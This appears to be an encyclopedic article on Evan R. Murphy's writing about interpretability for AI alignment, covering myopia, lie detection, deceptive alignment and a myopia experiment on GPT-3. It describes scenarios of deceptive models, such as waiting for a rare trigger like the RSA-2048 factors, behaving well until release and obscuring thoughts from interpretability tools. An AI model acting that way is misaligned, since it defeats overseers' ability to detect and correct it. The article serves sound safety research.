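# Evan R. Murphy on interpretability's potential for AI alignment and on affirmative safety

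## Evan R. Murphy's work and the question he began with

Evan R. Murphy is a Vancouver-based researcher in AI safety and governance who previously worked in software engineering. His early work concerns AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people want them to pursue. He published most of it on LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, two linked discussion sites where many alignment researchers post. His main subject there was interpretability, which he also calls "transparency", research that explains what a neural network computes by examining its internals. In 2022 he analyzed seven breakthroughs that interpretability might make, and ran an experiment with Megan Kinniment on whether language models look beyond the next token, the word or piece of a word they are about to produce. Later he moved toward regulation. In 2024 he and five co-authors proposed that AI developers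 should have to show that their systems are safe, a rule they called affirmative safety. He also worked on a Berkeley guide to managing AI risks.

Before this work, Murphy spent eleven years as a software engineer at Google and various startups. In an older profile he called himself an independent alignment researcher, and on the Alignment Forum he described his work as self-funded. By 26 February 2025, when he last updated his list of projects, he was a technical researcher at the AI Security Initiative, part of UC Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity, and sat on the board of AI Governance and Safety Canada. His undated Tech Policy Press contributor page, *Evan R. Murphy*, lists the same board seat but gives his Berkeley title as Non-Resident Research Fellow, which is probably more recent.

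His first posts were about how the field was run. In January 2022, *Promising posts on AF that have fallen through the cracks* discussed a technical post by Vanessa Kosoy and a co-author that had received no comments in over five weeks. Murphy looked through about 200 Alignment Forum posts for others like it: original research, more than two weeks old, well upvoted and without a reply. He argued that if there was even a 10% chance that the lack of replies was delaying someone's research, drawing attention back to such posts was an easy way to help. The discussion led to a proposal for a "needs feedback" tag.

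Two weeks later, Murphy asked readers to join a campaign aimed at the US National Science Foundation (NSF), which was collecting suggestions for topics to fund in 2023. He hoped a coordinated response might add millions of dollars in grants for AI safety. Some commenters feared that the money would fund pointless or even harmful work, or that academia would settle on the wrong framing of the problem and be slow to abandon it. One reply suggested asking only for interpretability grants, since concrete experimental work is less likely to stray from the problem. The NSF did later fund AI safety research, as the forum post *$20 million in NSF grants for safety research* reported, but it is unclear whether the campaign contributed.

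In July 2022 he also shared news of a bipartisan Senate bill on global catastrophic risks. A commenter on his post, *New US Senate Bill on X-Risk Mitigation*, pointed out that the bill would do little directly beyond creating a committee to write a report. Congress passed an altered version that December as part of the annual defense act. In March 2023 he linked to Harvard's news site for Steven Pinker's views on ChatGPT and artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the range of human abilities.

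### Karnofsky's question

Murphy organized his work on interpretability around a question from Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research. In *Important, actionable research questions for the most important century*, Karnofsky (2022) listed questions on which even a well-argued best guess would help people decide where to put money and effort. One was which "relatively well-scoped research activities" are most likely to help with alignment from the standpoint of longtermism, the view that the long-run future matters a great deal morally. To qualify, the work must bear on the hardest and most important parts of the alignment problem, and new researchers must be able to get up to speed and contribute without first adopting an unusual worldview or matching someone else's unspoken intuitions.

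Karnofsky thought that very little research passed both tests. Much of the research fitted into academic traditions but missed the hard parts, and much of the rest aimed at the hard parts but made no sense to intelligent outsiders. If someone could identify work that did both, funders could build fellowships, grant programs and prizes around it. To find such work, he suggested imagining the best case for each line of research and asking how confident one would then feel about deploying an AGI whose safety depended on it.

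Murphy chose interpretability as his candidate and set out to examine it on both counts in *Interpretability Research for the Most Important Century* (Murphy, 2022), a sequence of posts that he started as the final project of an introductory course on AGI safety. He published two posts on 12 May 2022, an introduction and a very long analysis of the relevance test. He announced a third on ease of entry, but the sequence still has only two. He therefore left half of Karnofsky's question unanswered, the half that matters most to a funder wondering whether there are enough capable people to spend a large sum of money on.

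### Four components of alignment

Murphy needed a list of the problem's parts to apply the relevance test. He drafted one, then adopted a finer version from Evan Hubinger, who was a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute at the time. Hubinger had judged every proposal in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) on four components.

Developers train a neural network by choosing an objective, in effect a score, and letting an automatic procedure adjust the network until it scores well. *Outer alignment* means that we would like a model that really pursued that objective. A call center that pays staff by the number of calls they finish has an outer alignment problem, because an employee who pursued that target would hang up on people. *Inner alignment* means that the trained model does pursue the objective. Suppose a driving instructor rightly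 wants a learner to stop at red lights, but the learner stops only because the instructor tenses up. This is an inner alignment problem, and the learner might drive through the first red light they meet alone.

The remaining two components concern whether anyone would use the proposal. *Training competitiveness* is whether a team with a reasonable lead could use the training method without losing that lead. *Performance competitiveness* is whether the finished product can do what people want advanced AI to do. Hubinger included both because doing nothing is also safe but leaves the world as it would have been. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), a later paper he wrote with colleagues, keeps the distinction but renames training competitiveness "implementation competitiveness".

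In discussions of inner alignment, a *mesa-optimizer* is a trained model that searches for ways to achieve a goal, which may differ from its training objective. It works like a chess player searching for a winning move, rather than a thermostat following a fixed rule. The case that worries researchers most is *deceptive alignment*, in which a model behaves well in training in order to pursue a different goal later. This strategy makes sense only for a model whose goal depends on what happens after training, so researchers are interested in *myopia*, which means optimizing for the immediate step or the current episode with no regard for what follows. A quiz contestant who thinks only about the present question is myopic per step, while one who plans across tonight's show but ignores next week's is myopic per episode.

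### From eleven proposals to one dependency

Murphy treated inner alignment as the hardest of the four components because he judged that none of Hubinger's eleven proposals could achieve it with any confidence using the technology of 2022. He granted that it is also hard to find a proposal that does well on all four. Some look promising on alignment but doubtful on competitiveness, such as microscope AI, in which people study what a model has learned instead of letting it act. Others are competitive but unsafe, such as reinforcement learning (training by reward) on a hand-written goal with no way to look inside the result.

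Murphy's case depends on his observation that all eleven proposals rely on transparency tools, though in different ways. He gave the count in a footnote.

| How the proposal relies on transparency tools | Proposals | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Its name includes them | Reinforcement learning; narrow reward modeling; debate | 3 |
| It uses relaxed adversarial training | Imitative amplification; approval-based amplification; recursive reward modeling; amplification with an auxiliary reinforcement learning objective; amplification alongside reinforcement learning | 5 |
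| People read knowledge out of a predictive model | Microscope AI | 1 |
| Tools check that a model thinks only about science and engineering | STEM AI | 1 |
| An overseer inspects the model at intervals | Imitative amplification with intermittent oversight | 1 |

The five proposals in the second row involve relaxed adversarial training. Ordinary adversarial training looks for inputs that make a model misbehave and trains the misbehavior away. In the relaxed version, an overseer estimates how likely the model is to act catastrophically, and training lowers that estimate. Murphy counted these proposals because Hubinger had argued in another essay that an overseer who cannot see a significant amount of what happens inside a model will struggle to guarantee anything meaningful about it.

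Murphy concluded from this that interpretability can never be a complete solution, because it must be paired with a method of training an aligned system. He had once thought that this made it secondary. After reading through the proposals and finding one after another stuck on a problem that interpretability could solve, he came to think interpretability was probably necessary for alignment, "or at least could be instrumentally very valuable".

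### How much a survey of eleven can show

The count is correct for the proposals as Hubinger described them, but those descriptions are a narrow sample. Hubinger warned that he had left out existing proposals, that he expected many new ones, and that he was presenting his own version of each approach, which its inventors might not endorse. He wrote the survey because earlier work had concentrated on outer alignment at the expense of inner alignment, so he made sure every entry had a component for both. Debate, for example, in which AI systems argue in front of a human judge, appears in the survey as debate "with transparency tools". The unanimity that impressed Murphy may partly reflect one researcher's preferred remedy for inner misalignment, added to other people's training schemes. Hubinger also supplied the step from relaxed adversarial training to transparency, which is the basis for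 counting five of the eleven proposals.

The eleven proposals also aren't independent of each other. Five are variants of amplification, in which a human answers questions with a model's help and the model then learns from the result. These five, along with debate and recursive reward modeling, share a template in which AI helps people supervise AI, with some further check for a model that has gone wrong. Because these seven proposals share a basic design, they are weaker evidence than seven separate designs would be.

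Other readers have broadly confirmed the pattern. AI Alignment Forum's *AI Oversight* quotes a 2022 post by Peter Barnett, who found that all but two of the proposals rely on something that can access the model's internals and check for misalignment. Barnett's count of nine and Murphy's of eleven can both be right, since Murphy counted any reliance on transparency tools. In *The Engineer's Interpretability Sequence (EIS) I*, Stephen Casper, posting as scasper (2023), wrote that almost every agenda for safe advanced AI incorporates interpretability in some way. His claim extends beyond these proposals, although these writers read the same forums and often the same survey.

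More recent writing allows for alternatives to interpretability. Joe Carlsmith's 2025 essay *Giving AIs safe motivations* divides the available tools into "behavioral science", which studies and controls what AIs do, and transparency. It treats interpretability as only one route to transparency. Another is to build agents whose workings people can follow, even though their components remain black boxes. If that worked, a proposal could get the transparency it needs with little or no interpretability in Murphy's sense. *Recommendations for technical AI safety research directions*, a list from researchers at Anthropic, also includes understanding a model's cognition as one of several directions.

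A proposal's need for interpretability also doesn't guarantee that interpretability will work. Hubinger thought that inspecting a finished model could plausibly catch one that had learned a convenient proxy for its objective, but would probably miss a deceptive one, because such a model would be trying to fool the inspection. He suggested that checks would have to run during training to prevent deception from starting. The survey therefore supports the claim that good enough interpretability would remove a serious obstacle if someone builds advanced AI along one of these lines. Murphy's stronger claim, that interpretability is "necessary", requires a reason to believe that no quite different approach will work, which no survey of existing proposals could provide.

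### What the argument set aside

Murphy deliberately limited the argument in other ways. He assumed that transformative AI would come from scaled-up versions of existing deep learning systems, and he did not cover governance or the misuse of AI that does what its operators want.

He took up that last problem in *AI Risk: Can We Thread the Needle?*, a 25-minute talk for newcomers at an effective altruism conference in Vancouver, and posted a recording in October 2025. In the talk, he considers three futures. In the first, AI progress stalls, which may leave more time for safety and governance work. In the second, AI advances rapidly and alignment fails. Murphy illustrated the difficulty of alignment with researcher Ajeya Cotra's analogy of an eight-year-old who has to hire adults to run a trillion-dollar company but can't tell which candidates are trustworthy. He added that "just pull the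 plug" is no longer a solution once people depend on the systems. In the third, alignment succeeds, but only for a few people, who use obedient AI to make their power permanent.

He argued that discussion of AI safety had given somewhat too much weight to misalignment, compared with the concentration of power that successful alignment could make possible. Later in the talk, he discussed interpretability, control over computing hardware and international coordination, and distinguished measures that help with both dangers from measures aimed at one. Murphy conceded that this part could have been more comprehensive. The worry about concentrated power is relevant to his 2022 case for interpretability, since a tool that lets operators confirm that an AI shares their goals works just as well for operators with bad goals.

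Murphy's estimates of the risk also depend heavily on who builds AGI. In undated forum comments, he put the chance of "massively catastrophic" misalignment below 20% if OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic, which he considered relatively cautious, built AGI first and could keep others from following. If a less cautious developer overtook them, or many others built AGI afterward, he put the chance above 50%, and perhaps between 75% and 90%. He based these figures on personal judgment, not a formal model. He regarded even the favorable case as unacceptable, and thought that if a particle accelerator or a biotechnology project carried a 1% chance of human extinction, the public would want it shut down until it could proceed safely.

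## Seven interpretability breakthroughs and what each would solve

Murphy's main post of May 2022 follows Karnofsky's advice to imagine the best case for a line of research. He thought interpretability had several best cases, so he described seven possible breakthroughs, ordered roughly from most ambitious to most attainable. For each one, he asked what it would do for the four components of alignment, then gave reasons to expect or doubt it.

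Most of the benefits begin with inner alignment, because developers can use an interpretability tool to check which goal a model learned. In imitative amplification, for example, a model learns to imitate a person who can consult copies of the model. Murphy agreed with Hubinger that this is probably a good objective, since a perfect imitation would behave like a huge tree of people consulting one another. But developers have no reliable way to tell whether the trained model is imitating or only appears to be. A tool that let them tell the difference would make the method usable, and so help with outer alignment too. Murphy argued that such tools would also help with performance, because several of the designs most likely to perform well need the same check. The tools could raise or lower training costs, since they would catch bad models early but might take a lot of computing power to run.

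| Breakthrough | What people could read from the network | Failure it would prevent | Other breakthroughs it includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Full understanding of any network | Everything it computes | Most inner misalignment, including deception | In principle, all the others |
| 2. Detecting mesa-optimizers and reading their goals | Whether the model searches for ways to reach a goal, and what the goal is | Releasing a model with the wrong goal | Verifying myopia; in the strong version, lie detection too |
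| 3. Reliable lie detection | Whether a statement is a lie | Lies about goals and plans | Verifying myopia; reading goals, under some conditions |
| 4. Verifying myopia | How far ahead the model's aims reach | Deceptive alignment | None |
| 5. Locating beliefs about observations | What the model thinks it has seen | Betrayal set off by a rare input | Verifying myopia |
| 6. Detecting models of humans | Whether, or how, the model represents people | Manipulation | None |
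| 7. Finding beliefs about training and deployment | How the model tells training from real use | Good behavior that stops after release | None |

### What each breakthrough would involve

Murphy took his tests for full understanding from Chris Olah, who pioneered the systematic study of neural networks' internals. Researchers could pass by having a theory of what every neuron does and proving it layer by layer, by showing that each layer's weights produce the next layer as the theory predicts. They could also pass by explaining every weight. In one vision model, for example, the connections from a wheel detector to a car detector should be positive only at the bottom, because that is where cars have wheels. Or they could write a working copy of the network by hand, without consulting the original. Murphy hoped that software could take over most of this work once people understood the basic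 circuits.

Reading a model's goals is a narrower task. In the weak version, the tools identify only goal-directed agents and their ultimate goals. In the strong version, they also interpret models that run on rules of thumb, and they reveal intermediate goals. Murphy knew of no substantial research on detecting mesa-optimizers in this way. He also pointed out that even a perfect check would not show developers how to train a model that passes, so they could keep training models and discarding them.

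For lie detection, Murphy imagined a "neural tell", a pattern of activity that appears whenever a model lies. An honest statement might involve only the circuitry that represents facts about the world, while a lie might also involve the circuitry the model uses to write fiction. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) starts from a similar premise, that deceptive and honest behavior should come from different internal algorithms. It also says interpretability is "very far" from providing the confidence needed for a major part of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. Murphy's standard was higher, since his detector must be right 100% of the time. Researchers would have to develop it on weak models, because training a powerful model to lie is dangerous, and then hope that powerful models had the same tell.

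Verifying myopia would rule out most deceptive alignment. Hubinger had argued that per-step myopia is much easier to verify than per-episode myopia. A tool would only have to detect whether the model plans over several steps at all, not whether a plan runs past the end of the episode. But debate, recursive reward modeling and STEM AI all need per-episode myopia.

If researchers could locate a model's beliefs about what it has observed, they could catch a deceptive model that is waiting for a signal. Murphy's example, which he took from Paul Christiano and Hubinger, is RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. Finding the primes probably takes too much computing for developers to show them to a model in training, but a model that stays in use long enough may come across them. A deceptive model could behave well until it sees the primes and then act against its operators.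 Ordinary adversarial training can't expose this plan, because the developers would need the primes to write the test. Relaxed adversarial training instead searches over what the model could believe it has seen. If the overseer can find the part of the network that represents having seen the primes, they can check what the model would do if it held that belief, without needing the primes themselves.

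The search must cover the right beliefs. Beth Barnes, whose summary Murphy quoted, noted that a search limited to whether the model thinks it is raining would probably find nothing. A search that is too broad might include strong evidence that people want something that looks like a betrayal, and so raise a false alarm. Joe Collman, who commented on Murphy's draft, thought some false alarms were acceptable as long as the procedure stayed affordable.

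Detecting whether an AI system models humans would mainly support STEM AI, the proposal to confine a system to science and engineering. A system that knows little about people would struggle to manipulate them or exploit flaws in their feedback. Murphy thought a simple yes-or-no detector was quite achievable, but a useful system may not be able to avoid modeling humans. He quoted two researchers who noted that designing a transit system requires some idea of its passengers, and that even an abstract puzzle contains information about whoever set it.

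With the last breakthrough, developers could release a model only in settings that match its beliefs about training, or train it until it expects no difference between training and real use. Either way, a deceptive model would lose its signal to start misbehaving. The first option restricts where people can use the model, and the second makes training more expensive. Neither stops a model that misbehaves at random a small fraction of the time, on the chance that one of those times comes after release.

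### The weight on myopia

Four of the seven breakthroughs would also allow people to verify that a model is myopic. A full account of a network, or of its goals, would show how far ahead it plans. An overseer with access to a model's beliefs could search for any that would make it pursue later rewards, and train them away. An overseer with a lie detector could get the same result by questioning the model.

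A forum analysis, *How interpretability can be impactful*, also singles out myopia as something to check for during training. Auditing a finished model requires nearly perfect tools, but checks during training can be less robust if they look for something that must come before deception, such as concern for the future. If a model needs some minimum number of training steps to go from losing its myopia to becoming deceptive, the checks only need to run that often.

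Much of the value of Murphy's list depends on whether myopic systems would be both useful and safe. Richard Ngo, another alignment researcher, doubted that they would be useful, since competent behavior over long periods seems to require thinking about long periods. Murphy was wary of this problem but thought some myopic designs could still compete. He also reported a thought experiment about safety from Donald Hobson, in which a model cares only about its reward in the current episode but believes in time travel. The model might behave well until its release, then take over the world, build a time machine and return to set its reward in that episode to infinity. The example requires a peculiar belief about physics, but it shows that a model that cares only about the current episode may still make long plans if it thinks the future can affect that episode.

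### A debate under a lie detector

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (ELK) is the problem of getting a model to report what it knows, including what it would otherwise withhold. Even a perfect lie detector would not be enough to solve it, because the model could refuse to answer. Murphy argued that combining lie detection with debate could solve it in some cases. In his example, two copies of a model debate in front of a human judge, who asks the first debater for its terminal goal, the goal it pursues for its own sake.

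If the debaters are myopic, the first replies that its goal is to win the present debate. The second concedes, because the detector would expose any lie, and the judge declares the first debater the winner. The judge now knows that the winner's goal is myopic. Murphy expected a myopic debater to answer other questions just as readily, since it loses nothing later by revealing what it knows.

If the debaters are non-myopic, the first might decline to answer. The second, which knows the answer because it is a copy, could then say that the first wants to win as many debates as possible. The detector would confirm that this is not a lie, so the second debater would win and the judge would learn that the goal extends beyond the present debate. Alternatively, both debaters might decline, ending the debate in a stalemate. The judge would not learn the goal, but Murphy argued that the refusal would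 show that the debaters care about something after this debate, because a debater that cared only about this one would have answered to win it. He wrote that such a system would make him "very nervous", and that he would probably retrain it until it either answered or became myopic.

Lie detection therefore gives the strong version of goal-reading only if the model is myopic. If the model is not myopic, lie detection gives the weak version, and only if one of the debaters talks.

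The example also assumes that the model knows its own goals. Murphy thought this reasonable for advanced AI, and suggested asking about hypothetical situations if the model couldn't state its goals directly. In footnotes, he acknowledged that a real model might answer with a messy set of rules of thumb that happens to correlate with winning, or object that the question is confused. He expected follow-up questions to resolve both problems. The debaters must also know about the detector, or one of them might lie. Murphy thought it would be hard to keep them from knowing about it, and impossible if they used it on each other.

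The example also assumes that a myopic debater's goal is to win. A model with some other short-term goal, such as avoiding difficult questions, might refuse to answer even though it is myopic. The developer would then mistake it for a non-myopic model and retrain it unnecessarily. Missing a lie is more dangerous because it would let a model with long-term plans pass as myopic, so the example needs a lie detector that never fails.

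### The ELK report's objection to debate

Murphy wrote about debate again in August 2022, in *Surprised by ELK report's counterexample to Debate, IDA*. The Alignment Research Center's report on ELK uses the example of SmartVault, an AI that guards a diamond and might learn to tamper with the cameras so that the diamond only appears safe. The goal is to train a "reporter" that reveals what SmartVault knows. Murphy had assumed that the report raised a fundamental objection to training the reporter with debate or a related method, iterated distillation and amplification (IDA). When he reread it, he found only one counterexample, which concerned how much computation the methods would need.

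The report argued that training a network to predict something can take much less computing power than training one to explain it. A future version of AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins, might need far less than a model that could explain why a protein folds as it does. Similarly, AI assistants that could teach people everything SmartVault has learned might need much more computing power than SmartVault itself. The report called for a solution that added only a little to the cost of an unaligned system. Within that limit, the reporter might answer every question correctly in training, then miss tampering that relied on knowledge no one had put into human terms.

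Murphy replied that a well-designed system would spend whatever the reporter needed, or use debate to choose the vault's actions in the first place. He also thought cost was an odd worry in this story, since it doesn't matter if someone else protects their diamond more cheaply. He imagined the owner of a stolen diamond admitting at a yacht party that he had bought the cheapest vault, and his friends reminding him that he had refused to pay five times more for one based on debate.

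Murphy acknowledged that the joke works for diamonds but not for AI companies racing one another, and he guessed that the report was referring to that race. His reply drops the requirement that makes the problem hard, and training cost was already a weak point of his seven scenarios. Still, he correctly identified the objection as one about competitiveness, and he became more optimistic about debate and IDA.

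### Limits that Murphy acknowledged

Murphy concluded that his most promising scenarios need nearly perfect versions of techniques that researchers had barely begun to develop. A lie detector that was right 99% of the time would be a great achievement, but a 1% error rate might be too risky with an AGI that was trying to deceive people.

A model might also obscure its own thinking. Murphy suggested that even a friendly AI could have reason to do this, to stop people from changing its goals. It might think a random thought every 200 to 500 milliseconds to confuse anyone reading its activity. He cited work by Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues showing that certain networks can be given a backdoor that no one can efficiently detect, even with access to the network's internals. Even when a model isn't hiding anything, single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, and advanced AI may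 use concepts that people don't have.

Murphy found no good answer to *suboptimality alignment*, in which a model behaves well only because of a mistake or a gap in its knowledge. Such a model might pass an inspection before release and then learn something that changes its behavior. Reading its goals would catch some cases, such as a bad goal that a factual error has kept harmless so far, but not a model that starts with the right goal and later decides that the goal makes no sense.

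Murphy gave no probabilities for any of the seven. He considered estimating them in a later post, but wanted the list to be stable first because small changes in a scenario could alter its odds considerably. His analysis shows that certain tools would be valuable if they existed, and which dangers would remain, but a funder can't decide whether to pay for the tools without knowing how likely they are to work. A perfect behavioral test that always predicted how a model would act after release would also solve inner alignment, as would the best case of several other kinds of research. Murphy recognized this and called for a side-by-side comparison of interpretability with the alternatives, but did not carry it out.

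### A quiet reception

As of April 2026, Murphy's LessWrong page showed 58 points for the main post and 22 for the one on ELK, with no comments on either. Murphy had gathered criticism of a draft of the main post from several people and a reading group. Lee Sharkey's *Circumventing interpretability* (2022) later cited him among earlier writers on how an AI might hide its thoughts, and built on that part of his analysis, which gives a reason the seven scenarios might fail. Sharkey also thanked Murphy for comments.

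### The wider argument over interpretability

Interpretability later gained a much more prominent advocate in Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), he argued that outward behavior is poor evidence about deception, much as asking people whether they are terrorists is a poor way to find terrorists. He wanted an "MRI for AI" that could find a wide range of problems, and bet strongly that researchers would have one within five to ten years. He worried that this might be too late, because extremely powerful AI could arrive in 2026 or 2027. Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. This goal is ambitious, but detecting most problems is a much lower standard than the perfect detection that Murphy's debate requires.

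*Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) makes the stronger claim that no one can fully establish alignment without interpretability, because alignment concerns what a model optimizes for. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) supports part of this, noting that training on human feedback improves surface behavior but reveals little about whether a model has adopted the desired values or merely imitates them.

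Charbel-Raphaël Segerie (2023) made the most sweeping attack in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, arguing that for almost any safety purpose, some other method would probably work better. To catch deception, for example, developers could build systems that reason in readable English and monitor that reasoning. He cited Hubinger's ranking of eight levels of interpretability, in which only the top two offer any way to combat deception, and judged that the field had reached level two. He also quoted Hubinger's warning that a deceptive model may not be thinking about deception when someone inspects it, just as a factory cleaning robot has no plans for a jungle. This is a serious problem for lie detection, and perhaps for reading goals, because inspection can't find a plan the model hasn't formed yet.

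Segerie was more favorable toward relaxed adversarial training, the basis of Murphy's fifth breakthrough. He found a version of it promising, though underspecified and without guarantees, and warned that it would have to work before a model learned to deceive. He also argued that interpretability could give people a false sense of control and speed up AI development, and that many dangers would remain even if it succeeded completely, just as nuclear weapons are still dangerous although people fully understand how they work.

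Murphy had conceded much of this in advance. He had discussed concealment and alien concepts, set misuse aside, and said that interpretability could not be a complete solution. He accepted that it might speed up AI development but agreed with Olah, who expected the gain in safety to be larger. Segerie's point about alternatives is the only one that can't be answered from Murphy's analysis, because answering it requires the comparison Murphy didn't make.

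Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's work on reverse-engineering neural networks, once believed that interpretability was the realistic route to highly reliable safeguards. In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, Nanda (2025) rejected that view. He thought that critics of behavioral testing were holding it to a standard that interpretability couldn't meet either. Interpretability tools miss things, and researchers have no independent record of what a network is doing to check their explanations against. He did not expect current research to produce highly reliable safeguards for superintelligent systems by any method, and recommended interpretability as one layer of defense among several.

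His team changed its work accordingly. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes a move from ambitious reverse-engineering to practical safety problems on which researchers can measure progress. Nanda (2025) confirmed in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that the team no longer aims for Murphy's first breakthrough, full understanding of any network. In an interview with Rob Wiblin that July, he had described a more modest hope of identifying 90% of the concepts a model uses, 90% of the time, and relying on other techniques for the rest. Murphy had raised the question of partial success in 2022, when he listed as further work whether a good but imperfect lie detector might be enough if developers combined it with another tool, such as one that detects models of humans.

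## What experiments show about the scenarios

Seven months after he published the list, Murphy tried to test one of its subjects directly. In December 2022 he and Megan Kinniment posted an experiment on myopia in language models, the first public test for it that they knew of. Kinniment did most of the design, and Murphy most of the implementation and writing.

Murphy and Kinniment define myopia in terms of loss, the penalty that training assigns to a poor prediction. A myopic language model chooses the next token using only what it learned for reducing its loss on that token. A non-myopic one can choose a token with a higher loss to get a lower total loss over several tokens. They expected base models such as GPT-3 to be myopic, because training scores these models on one token at a time. They expected less myopia after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model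 on people's ratings of whole responses. Early tokens influence the rest of a response, so a model that anticipated the later text could earn higher ratings.

### A choice between A and B

In each prompt, Murphy and Kinniment gave the model two answers, labeled A and B, and told it to pick either with equal probability. One answer might be a polite offer of help and the other a string of profanity and false claims. They recorded only the probability the model gave to each letter as its next token. Because the letters themselves are neutral, they reasoned that a model that gave less probability to the toxic option's letter must be anticipating what it would write after the letter.

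They ran over 1,000 prompts, in different orders, on base GPT-3 models and on four InstructGPT models, which OpenAI had fine-tuned to follow instructions. Control prompts paired two harmless options or two toxic ones. Three of the four InstructGPT models leaned noticeably away from the toxic option, compared with the base models and with their own nearly even choices on the control prompts.

Murphy and Kinniment later realized that a myopic model could do the same. In the prompt, the letter A is next to the offensive text. If fine-tuning taught the model to lower the probability of anything that appears in unpleasant surroundings, the model would avoid "A" without anticipating any later words. They concluded that the experiment could not show which explanation was right, and that nobody could be certain which rule the model followed without good tools for looking inside it.

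The result is also less certain than its error bars suggest. The prompts came from about 32 sets of options and about 25 templates, so many were near-copies of one another. Murphy and Kinniment advised readers to widen the bars somewhat. In the extreme case, where the template made no difference, 1,000 prompts would amount to 32 independent observations, and the bars should be √(1000/32), or about 5.6, times as wide. All four InstructGPT models also leaned slightly in one direction on the control prompts, where there should have been no lean. Murphy and Kinniment could not explain this, though the lean would fall within wider error bars.

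These models were also not quite the kind that the hypothesis was about. In late November 2022, OpenAI clarified that it had trained three of the four by supervised fine-tuning on human-written demonstrations and on model outputs that reviewers had rated 7 out of 7. It was unclear how OpenAI had trained the fourth, text-ada-001. Reviewers judged whole responses, but the models then learned to imitate the best ones token by token. A model that imitated them well would avoid a letter that seldom begins a highly rated response, without trading one token off against another.

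### The follow-up

Murphy and Kinniment had already started a second experiment to separate the two explanations. Some prompts would call for only a letter, as before. Others would imply that the model should also repeat the option's text, for instance by telling it to say one sentence if a coin landed heads and another if it landed tails. A bad association between the letter and the nearby text should affect the model's choice about equally in both cases. But if the model was avoiding the toxic option because it would then have to write the toxic text, it should avoid that option more strongly when the prompt implies repetition. They promised to post the results, but Murphy's list of posts includes no such post.

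They also suggested a test for base models. Suppose the word "this" appears in 9,999 ordinary sentences in a training set, and once followed by an odd symbol and a long run of the letter "a", which is very easy to predict. A model that regularly produced the symbol after "this" would be making a bad guess now to reach easy text later. They acknowledged that such cases would be hard to find in a huge training set.

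### Objections to the definition

Gwern, a commenter on the post, thought it obvious that language models look ahead, because a model can't choose well between "a" and "an" without at least roughly predicting the noun that follows. He gave GPT-3 a sentence about an orange predator from India in a zoo, and it was more likely to choose "a", as in "a tiger". When the sentence described a clever orange ape from Indonesia, GPT-3 split 55 to 45 between "a" and "an". Gwern attributed the near-even split to people's confusion about which article "orangutan" takes.

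The authors accepted that GPT-3 was probably inferring later words, but not that this made it non-myopic. Inferring "orangutan" helps the model predict the next token, "an". A non-myopic model would predict "an" less accurately in order to predict "orangutan" better. They thought only this kind of trade-off pointed toward the long-term scheming that makes non-myopia dangerous.

Another commenter argued that the definition makes no distinction at all for a well-trained base model. A loss is *proper* if a model minimizes its expected loss by giving the true probabilities. The standard training loss is proper, and for a text of two tokens it splits into two parts, where *q* is the model's probability:

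−log *q*(x₁, x₂) = −log *q*(x₁) − log *q*(x₂ | x₁)

The first part is lowest on average when *q*(x₁) is the true probability of the first token, and the second part is lowest on average when *q*(x₂ | x₁) is the true probability of the second token given the first. Multiplying these two probabilities gives the true probability of the whole text. A model that greedily minimizes its loss on each token therefore makes the same predictions as one that looks ahead.

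The argument is sound for base models because their training text is fixed, so a model's guess about the first token doesn't change the second. It suggests that the test with the odd symbol would find nothing in a well-trained base model, as Murphy and Kinniment expected. The argument does not cover RLHF, where people rate text that the model writes.

A third objection also applies to RLHF. A commenter imagined a prompt saying that the AI in a dialogue is never offensive. Even a model that only predicts text would avoid a letter that leads to an insult, because the insult would not fit the description. The authors agreed, and said they would not count steering under such a prompt as evidence of non-myopia. The commenter then described two more models, one trained to imitate the prompted model and one rewarded at the end of each conversation for staying inoffensive. All three would avoid the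 letter, and the commenter asked why some should be called myopic and others not.

The authors answered that the difference lay in the training and the prompt. They could not think of a plausible myopic algorithm that would both result from the rewarded model's training and produce its behavior, though they invited others to look for one. This is a weak basis for a conclusion, since they had already overlooked a myopic explanation in their first experiment. The same commenter doubted that this type of myopia was among the five most important risk factors for deceptive alignment. Another, Adly, noted that beam search, which compares several possible continuations before choosing one, would remove almost all myopia within a sentence but would hardly affect whether an AI is safe.

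### Planning inside language models

Later researchers looked inside the models, as Murphy had wanted, but they measured planning, which a model can do while remaining myopic in his sense.

In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) ran what amounts to Gwern's test on five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). "Someone who handles financial records is" should lead to "an" only if the model already represents "accountant". The two smallest models always chose "a", and only the largest chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases that required it. The researchers found internal features that represented the coming noun. Switching these features off made the models worse at choosing "an", and multiplying the features' activity by five made the models better at it.

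Rhyming calls for planning further ahead. Anthropic researchers had shown that Claude 3.5 Haiku, given a line ending in "grab it", represented "rabbit" internally before it began the next line. When they suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a different line ending in "habit". Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, gave the same line to the much smaller Gemma-2-2B. Its next line also ended with "habit", but the features for that word affected the output only at the last moment, so the model had improvised. On programming problems it switched between planning and improvising, sometimes from one token to the next. Hanna and Ameisen could steer their larger models to a new rhyme about 40% of the time, but the words leading up to the new rhyme set it up no better than the original words did.

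A model can also hold information about a later word without using it. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) trained probes on models with up to 70 billion parameters. Probes are simple classifiers that read a property from a network's activity. In the largest model of each of three families, they could predict a couplet's coming rhyme from activity at the line break. The researchers then replaced that activity with activity from a couplet with a different rhyme. This changed the rhyme up to 63% of the time in Gemma-3-27B (95% interval 48% to 78%, from five pairs of prompts). It had almost no effect in every other model, because those models relied on the rhyming word in the first line instead. A myopia detector built only on probes would have flagged Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B for plans they weren't using.

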